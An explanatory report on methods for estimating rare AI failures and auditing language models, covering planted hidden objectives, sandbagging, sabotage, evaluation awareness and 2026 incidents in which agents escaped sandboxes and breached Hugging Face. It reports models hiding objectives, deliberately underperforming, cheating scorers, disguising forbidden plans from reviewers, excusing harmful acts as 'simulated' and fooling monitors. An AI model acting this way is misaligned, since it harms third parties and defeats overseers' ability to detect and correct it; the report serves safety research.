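The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the height of rare floods. For many kinds of data, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They give reasons to expect this distribution in language models but don't prove it occurs, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

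Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes only one run of the model being tested per query.

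The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2,500. Forecasts from samples of 1,000 had average errors of 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, smaller than those from samples of 100. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

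Jones and colleagues did better at forecasting how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability when none in the sample had. Their forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while those from the bell curve were off by a factor of thousands. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the queries, which can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is about 86%.

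A more realistic test counted any answer that contained a key term, such as a necessary ingredient. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But Jones and colleagues had to collect at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, at least a million in all, to find the elicitation probabilities. With 100 answers per query, they also couldn't detect probabilities much below 1%, so this test covered easier cases than the others.

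Jones and colleagues also tested the method on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave a model various sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would increase its power or keep it from being shut down. They then forecast the highest probability of the model choosing that action among many more sets of instructions. When no set in the sample had made that choice more likely than not, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, a modest improvement on the 18 points for the bell curve. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does with more freedom.

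All of these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the sample. Attackers who study a model and change their approach violate this assumption, as do customers who find new uses for it. The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the samples, whereas a billion queries is a million times a sample of 1,000. In the example above, the line would put the elicitation probability of the worst of a billion queries at about 45%, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. If it does, the worst query's elicitation probability approaches 100% as use grows, so the method can forecast when a failure will become likely but can never show that one won't happen.

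Some failures may give no warning in the test sample. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If every test query suggests that the year is 2025, the highest elicitation probabilities may reveal nothing about the model's later behavior. Evidence of such a failure would have to come from examining the network itself.

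### Shorter proofs from understanding

A proof based on a network's weights can cover inputs that nobody has sampled. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues looked for short proofs that a network's accuracy is above some level. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how the parts of a trained network produce its output. Gross and colleagues trained very small transformers to read several numbers and return the largest.

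If the network reads four numbers, each from 0 to 63, it has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but this doesn't scale. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^47 possible inputs of just ten words.

Suppose researchers find that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. In a simplified version of the proof, they check how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs. They then use about 4,000 more comparisons to check how strongly copying each of the 64 numbers favours that number over the others. The proof therefore takes about 8,000 comparisons instead of 16.8 million runs of the network.

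The shorter proof gives a looser bound because it has to assume the worst case for everything it skips. Suppose that copying puts the right answer ahead by 5 points, and that the proof skips ten small effects, each of which can move the lead by one point in either direction. In the worst case they reduce the lead by 10 points, so the proof can't count this input as correct. But if each effect were equally likely to add or subtract a point, independently of the others, they would overturn the right answer only about 5% of the time. A developer can get a tighter bound by checking some of the ten effects exactly, but this makes the proof longer.

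Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. A more faithful explanation also gives a tighter bound, so researchers can use the bound to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this and cites two later papers on the method. But Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they identify the build-up of small, patternless errors as a key obstacle. The transformers they tested had a single layer and lacked some standard components of language models.

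Even a good bound on accuracy may provide little information about rare disasters. A proof that a model answers at least 99% of queries correctly would still allow ten million wrong answers in a billion, any of which could be catastrophic. Ruling out a one-in-a-billion failure this way would require an almost perfectly tight bound.

### Assuming independence until someone finds structure

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, has tried giving up the worst-case assumption. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu consider what they call heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent unless there is a reason to think they are related.

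The center's progress report for 2025 gives a simple example. Eric, in *ARC progress update*, supposes that a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Seeing even one such failure would take around 10^18 random trials, but a few million are enough to estimate each condition separately.

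Suppose someone then notices that the second condition holds whenever the first does. The estimate rises to 10⁻¹², a million times higher. A heuristic estimate is therefore only as good as the search for structure behind it, whereas new information can't overturn a sound proof in this way. The danger is greatest if training has linked the conditions in a way nobody has noticed, because the estimate could then be far too low.

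Mathematicians have long used such reasoning. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions an argument of this kind that Erdős and Ulam gave for Fermat's last theorem, decades before anyone proved it. Often there is no alternative, because it is hard to prove that something has no pattern. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of the digits of π, which appear to be evenly distributed, though nobody has proved it. The same difficulty arises when a compact proof has to bound many small effects that probably cancel out.

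Christiano and colleagues left open the problem of finding a general rule that accepts sound heuristic arguments and rejects spurious ones. Without such a rule, a developer could cite the relationships that make a model look safe and leave out those that make it look dangerous.

### Outputs as rare as one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several ways to estimate rare events on language models with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random text of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They tried to estimate how often the model would rank a particular token, a word or piece of a word, as most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

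To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random texts of each kind. A one-in-a-billion token would come up only about four times, so these estimates are rough for the rarest tokens. The methods they tested could use only 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually miss such a token entirely.

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which oversamples inputs that are more likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a model produces a certain token 10% of the time when a text starts with a particular rare word, and never otherwise. One text in a million starts with that word. If researchers put it at the start of half their texts, they will see the token in 5% of them. This makes the word 500,000 times as common, so they divide 5% by 500,000 and get the right answer, one in ten million.

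In practice, researchers don't know which inputs cause the rare output. One of Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods estimates how much each token contributes to that output on its own. The other changes a text one token at a time to search for combinations that cause the output, using an idea from a program that finds jailbreaks. Any red-teaming method can be used to estimate the output's probability if researchers can calculate how much more common the method makes each input.

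The other two methods work without finding an input that causes the rare output. The more sophisticated method records the model's internal state just before it chooses a token and splits that state into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the rare token. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score.

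Both importance-sampling methods did better than recombining internal states, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was hardly better than guessing the same number for every token. Searching for combinations worked best on the larger models, probably because words interact more in them. This is a fairly good result for flaw-finding, since a search for failures can also estimate how common they are.

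But a search doesn't help if it can't find a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but we can easily estimate that code's probability by treating the output as random. A model with a well-hidden trigger might be just as hard to search, but treating its behaviour as random could be a serious mistake.

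When a method found nothing, it often gave an estimate of zero, which Wu and Hilton's measure of error couldn't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know those probabilities in real use. They also find that recombining internal states tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because parts that are uncorrelated on average can still be related in extreme cases.

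Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each stage, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the token and generates similar ones from them. It was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, recombination could score better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophe might prefer overestimates, but would have to accept more false alarms.

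The failures in all these experiments are far simpler than the ones that matter most. They involve a single token and text made of randomly drawn words, whereas a harmful plan may take thousands of tokens. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to define more complex failures, for example by asking GPT-4 whether code contains bugs. The estimate would then be for code that GPT-4 labels as buggy, so GPT-4's errors would become part of the specification.

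### Random networks and trained ones

By 2025 the center had set a clearer goal, to match or beat random sampling with the same amount of computing. Eric reports that its researchers had done so for some problems in pure mathematics and were making progress on a two-layer network with one trained layer. In May 2026 the center published a result for networks with random weights, as networks have before training.

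The method tracks the averages of the network's internal values, how pairs of them vary together, and sometimes more complicated relationships. It calculates how each layer changes these quantities, without running the network on any input. In a wide random network, the internal values nearly follow a bell curve, so a few such quantities describe them well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves that for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, its best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor of about the network's width. The proof applies to networks with a simpler kind of internal function than most of the paper's experiments used.

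In experiments on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, the method sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its advantage was even larger for rare events, and it was sometimes within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than sampling could detect with similar computing. However, it often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers hadn't optimised it for real hardware.

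Training creates the kind of structure that this method ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026, shows how hard it is to account for that structure. One network with 10 parameters finds the smaller of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. The center's researchers calculated this rate from the weights with a handful of operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 parameters that finds the second-largest of three numbers, they roughly matched sampling. They couldn't match it for a network with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten, and said doing so would be a major breakthrough.

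In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the center's executive director gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. According to the post, nobody can yet use the workings of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to predict how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems. The director thinks it very likely that good explanations of such behaviour exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is about as easy as training the model.

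### Guarantees, assumptions and scale

| Method | What it provides | Main assumptions | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from near misses | An estimate, sometimes wrong by a factor of thousands | Later queries resemble the sample, and the line stays straight | Commercial models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Heuristic estimates | An estimate that new information can overturn | Parts are independent unless someone finds a relationship | Wide random networks, four-layer language models and tiny trained networks |
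| Compact proofs | A guaranteed minimum accuracy, often well below the true figure | The inputs follow a stated distribution, and the proof is sound | One-layer transformers on a toy task |

Researchers have obtained stronger guarantees only on smaller networks. The methods also need very different amounts of computing. Extrapolation needs a few hundred or a few thousand queries, though measuring each query's elicitation probability can take many answers. Eric suggests that finding an explanation of a network might take as much computing as training it, and calls that a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe. A developer in a close race might not accept doubling its computing, and nobody has shown that even this would be enough for a large model.

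For now, only extrapolation is of much practical use to developers of large language models. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing it after release and using the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning signal. This would let the developer update the forecast as people find new uses for the model. A forecast of harmful answers within a week of release is a good reason to delay, but a forecast of none is a much weaker reason to go ahead, because a new kind of query or a determined attacker could soon make it irrelevant.

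## Audits of language models with planted flaws

Jones and colleagues could forecast how often a model would give harmful answers because they had already decided which answers to count. But the auditor of a new model often doesn't know what might be wrong with it. To measure how often auditors find a flaw when there is one, researchers can train a flaw into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it.

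### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The flaw they planted involved reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judgement. Reward models have biases, and a language model can learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers.

According to Anthropic, the researchers trained the flaw into the model in three stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and finally trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The finished model also exploited biases that it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, not just a set of habits.

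Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their techniques included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that automated prompting also failed to reveal the objective of a public copy of the model.

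With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 20% to over 99%. Only one team had restricted access, so we also can't be sure that the restriction caused its failure, though the public copy's resistance to prompting makes that explanation more likely.

### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, describes three auditing agents. One investigated the model with the hidden objective and found it in 13% of its runs, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. When researchers ran many copies of the agent and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

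Four independent runs would have about a 43% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴). If the pool contained more than four runs, either the runs tended to fail together or combining them lost some correct answers.

The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified. In 88% of its runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

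In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried automated auditing on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in an open model, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they made four versions of the model, varying how they taught the behaviour and how they taught the model not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each of the 56 versions 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

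With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue plain text from many different openings written by a second AI model instead of answering a user, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. One tool meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed false leads.

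Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker kind of training against confessing. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points.

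If a model starts with a 50% chance of having such a flaw, and its auditors never raise false alarms, a clean audit lowers that chance to 30% when auditors detect 58% of flaws, but only to 44% when they detect 22%. As Sheshadri's team point out, nobody knows which kind of planted flaw is the best guide to flaws in future models, so a developer can't tell which detection rate to use.

Prompting worked best here, even though access to internals and training data had been so useful in the earlier game. One reason may be that Sheshadri's agent had no tool for searching training data. It also made poor use of the tools it had. The agent never tried a simpler text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the flaw, which was writing code that passes only the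 known tests. A more capable agent might do better with the same evidence.

### False alarms

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a flawed one. For this reason, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models in its game. A model *sandbags* when it hides what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. A red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not. It gave the sound models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

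After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three sound models. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their transcripts looked like genuine failures. Tools that read the models' internal activity did somewhat better, but double negatives caused false alarms with these tools too.

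The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they identified the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same number they would have got right by calling every model a sandbagger.

The flaw was much easier to fix than to detect. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the sound models too, so improvement was not a reliable sign of sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know how capable a model is can give every model this training without working out which ones are sandbagging. Taylor's group recommend this for now, but warn that models that sandbag without being trained to may be harder to correct.

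In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) obtained a much better result with an easier target. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two versions without this flaw. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, following Anthropic's pre-release procedure. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

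The agent's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always noted the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries, many of which described other bad behaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

| Audit | Planted flaws found | Sound models flagged |
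|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None in the game |
| Hidden objective, one AI agent | In 13% of runs | None in the game |
| AuditBench, AI agent with the best tool | In 58% of runs | None in the game |
| Sandbagging, human team, no training allowed | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Overt sabotage, person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The two audits that included sound models covered only ten models in total, too few for precise error rates. They do show that human auditors can do very well when nobody tried to hide the flaw and very badly when a skilled team hid it.

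### Cheaper searches and cheaper repairs

AI agents have greatly reduced the time people need to spend searching for flaws. In Treutlein's experiment, a person needed two hours to judge five models, compared with 160 person-hours in the first phase of the sandbagging game. Those two hours don't include building or running the agent, and the task was easier than in the game.

Agents also make it possible to search sets of records too large for people to read. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million and worked 2,000 hours a year would have needed nearly 400 years.

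Repairs are also taking less effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Researchers had already chosen each failure and the benchmarks that measured it, so the study did not test whether the agents could find flaws. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each in about half an hour on one processor, and built on what had worked.

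For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because they could test and revise about 150 methods per failure, while the human researchers could not revise theirs.

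Chen's team estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, against $150 for a human researcher. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the processors they use for training. That is less than the $1,200 for one person to work on an idea for the full eight hours allowed.

The repaired models may have lost some ability. The study rejected any method that caused a statistically significant drop in general capability, but its samples were small enough that only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. Any one of these falls could be due to chance, but if the results were independent and a rise was as likely as a fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. A developer who used these methods might therefore end up with a less useful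 product than a rival's.

Automated repair also needs supervision. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating. In most of these cases the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 was a method the study reported as best. Chen's team note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

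### Planted flaws and natural ones

All of these detection rates are for flaws that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internal activity. A flaw that develops gradually over long and varied training might leave no such trace. On the other hand, the red team in the sandbagging game knew the auditors' methods and designed its models to defeat them, which may have made its flaws harder to find than most natural ones.

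Four incidents in 2026 later tested Anthropic's audits against flaws that nobody had planted. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet but weren't. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its audits before release had found milder forms of both problems but had not warned of anything this severe.

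These models did not try to hide what they did, so the flaw was as overt as the sabotage that Treutlein's auditor caught. The audits missed its severity because nobody had created the conditions that brought it out. Anthropic had never tested the models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Games with planted flaws are a poor measure of the risk that auditors will miss a flaw in this way when the planted flaw shows up in ordinary use or the auditors know roughly where to look. Treutlein's saboteurs, for instance, were easier to catch because they also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

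Finding the first example was the hard part, and it happened outside the audit. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could build a test that simulated the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in the simulation, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test can mislead, even when it covers the right situation, if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure how often a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested. They reported that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

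If a model recognised tests at random and behaved well whenever it did, this rise would only slightly weaken the evidence from testing. A thousand clean tests would count as 794, and the 95% bound on the failure rate would go from 0.30% to 0.38%. But recognition probably isn't random, because a test that offers an obvious chance to do serious harm is likely to look more artificial than a routine request. The model may therefore recognise exactly the tests that matter most. The 20.6% may also be too low, because models don't always write down what they have noticed.

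In a test, one of Treutlein's saboteurs refused an unauthorised request, which looked like good behaviour. In its reasoning, however, it had considered that the request might be a trap, and that refusing could win it the trust it needed for real sabotage later. The auditors could read that reasoning, but a model that reasoned without writing it down would have passed. Treutlein's team did not train any saboteur to recognise tests and behave well in them, and they list this as future work.

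Newer measurements show that the opposite mistake, taking a real environment for a test, is also dangerous. In the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while acting on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the incidents with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the environment was real. The model seems to have used its belief that it was in a test partly as an excuse to continue.

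This makes the 30% figure for the newer models hard to interpret. These models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In a real system they might have behaved well, or they might have used the same excuse. Anthropic also measured how often models in training justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or computer task was simulated. For Mythos 5 the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. The late rate for its successor, Mythos 5.1, was 0.022%. These rates include only bad acts justified this way, so they aren't comparable with the 20.6% figure, which includes any mention of being tested.

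### The bumpers proposal

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* suggests that audits can provide some basis for trusting a powerful AI despite such weaknesses. It compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, in which bumpers along the gutters help a badly aimed ball hit some pins. Developers may not know how to train a model correctly at the first attempt, but they can set up enough checks to notice when they have failed and then try again.

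In the essay's plan, developers train a model by ordinary methods and audit it at several points, using many techniques in parallel. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause, go back to a point in training before the problem arose, change something and continue from there. They repeat this until they find no more warning signs, or until they have failed so consistently that they conclude they need a different plan. They keep monitoring the model after release, and if they find a serious warning sign, they look for its cause again.

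This strategy assumes that the process will reach a model with no warning signs after fairly few attempts, and that such a model is very likely to be safe. The essay acknowledges that neither assumption is certain, and that the approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. It defends the strategy mainly on the grounds that time is short, since AI systems able to do much of the work of AI research might be only a couple of years away and competition leaves developers unable to wait for a full theory. It argues that building and testing checks would be an easier way to reach whatever confidence is realistic in that time.

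This is close to the position Fox and Sotala defended against Yudkowsky in 2013, but the essay explains more specifically why imperfect measures might be enough. It claims that about half a dozen good, largely independent checks would catch any dangerous misalignment in a system of roughly human ability, though probably none of them would be reliable alone.

### How three checks combine

Suppose that a developer has three checks, each of which misses 20% of flaws. If they miss flaws independently, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is

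0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

If the checks always miss the same flaws, the chance is still 20%, and the second and third add nothing.

Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 10% of flaws are of a kind that none of the checks can detect, and that each check independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each check still misses 20% of flaws overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9). But the chance that all three miss is

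0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101, or about 10%.

That is more than twelve times the figure for independent checks, though each of the three checks, tested separately, would show the same 20% miss rate in both cases. Adding three more checks of the same sort would reduce the independent figure to less than one in 10,000 but leave the other figure at 10%.

Evaluation awareness is one plausible source of such correlation. A model that recognises tests could pass any number of behavioural checks, but this wouldn't help it pass a search of its training data, which doesn't depend on how it behaves. The best checks to add are therefore those that would fail for different reasons from the existing ones, even if each is weaker than another behavioural test would be.

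The 2026 incidents provide an example of correlated failure. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, itself an AI model, would have flagged what Mythos 5 did. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half. But in another incident, the monitor caught the model mainly because the model had noted the harm in its reasoning. A developer could run one monitor with access to the reasoning and one without, since each catches something the other misses.

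### Training against the checks

The bumpers essay acknowledges a further problem with repeated correction. When developers change a model because a check found something, they may remove only what the check was detecting and leave the underlying flaw in place. After enough rounds, the model could pass the checks and still be dangerous.

Sheshadri's team deliberately produced this effect in the AuditBench models. At first the models often confessed their planted behaviours when asked, so the team collected the questions that drew out confessions and trained the models to answer them without confessing. Confessions became much rarer, but every model still showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Anyone relying on confessions as a check would have thought that the training had removed the planted behaviours.

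Selection causes trouble even if the model learns nothing about the checks. Let f be the chance that any one attempt at training produces a flawed model, and m the chance that a flawed model passes all the checks. If sound models always pass and the developer keeps trying until a model passes, the chance that this model is flawed is

f × m / (f × m + 1 − f).

With m at 10%, the final risk is about 9% if f is 50% and about 47% if f is 90%. The developer doesn't know f, but the number of failed attempts is evidence about it. A model should pass after about two attempts if f is 50% and after about five if f is 90%, so a developer who has needed many attempts should have less confidence in the model that finally passes. With independent checks and m at 0.8%, the final risk would be under 7% even with f at 90%.

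The essay replies that how quickly the checks wear out depends on their quality and variety. An unlucky developer with only two or three checks might end up with a dangerous model after a handful of rounds. The essay considers it plausible that developers with excellent versions of all the checks it lists could go through thousands of rounds without much harm. It also recommends that developers fix the cause of a warning sign, such as a badly designed reward or a batch of mislabelled data, rather than just train the symptom away, and that they test the whole set of checks by having a red team build a misaligned model designed to get past them. The red team's failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, since a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

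Chen's results give this reply some support. When agents trained a model to do well on a single benchmark, the improvements did not carry over to others, but they did when the agents had to improve scores on three to five different benchmarks at once. Those improvements also carried over to conversations with an automated auditor that had played no part in choosing the method. But these were small models with known failures and no reason to resist correction, so it is still a guess that thousands of rounds could be run without much harm.

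A developer can slow the checks' loss of reliability by keeping some of them out of the loop of testing and retraining and using them only for a final decision. This works only if failing a reserved check has consequences. If the developer responds by retraining the model, the check becomes part of the loop. Starting again may mean discarding an expensive training run, and according to the essay, the plan works only if competitors and regulators leave developers enough time to start again.

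The essay limits its claims to systems that are not far beyond human ability. A model that understood AI safety much better than its auditors might get past the checks in a way that no human red team had thought of. The essay predicts that by then developers will have human-level AI researchers to help them find better methods. That would help only if the earlier checks had correctly judged those AIs to be safe.

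## OpenAI's 2026 incidents and the turn to safety cases

Anthropic's bumpers plan depends on developers finding a flaw, going back and trying again before anyone gets hurt. In July 2026, a test at OpenAI itself caused harm. The company was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. AI agents running on those models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry.

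OpenAI runs such tests in a *sandbox*, a computer environment meant to be cut off from everything else. It also leaves out some of the safeguards its released products have, to find out the most a model could do. This is reasonable if the sandbox contains the model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. But the agents could use a service for installing software, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data.

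Earlier tests could show only that the sandbox had held against its attackers so far, and the agents in July were evidently better attackers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, investigated independently. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI's account is similar. Most of the agents already had the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The scorer didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

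The evaluation also included tasks that may have had no solution. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks as they put in more effort. Impossible tasks had also played a part in Anthropic's incidents.

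### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI had about six weeks' notice that its isolation wasn't working. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first successful escape onto the internet to 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed such access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the software service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They closed the holes they knew about and evaluations resumed on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

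The leaders of the July response did not know that agents had been passing messages to one another, although another team had seen this in May. OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

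Flaw-finding had worked in one sense, because people at OpenAI found the problem in time. But they repaired particular holes without changing the agents' tendency to attack their own sandbox, much as a developer might train away a symptom without fixing the underlying flaw.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is weak evidence about the monitors it had in July, because hindsight has since helped its investigators recognise this kind of behaviour better. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the one on 27 June changed nothing.

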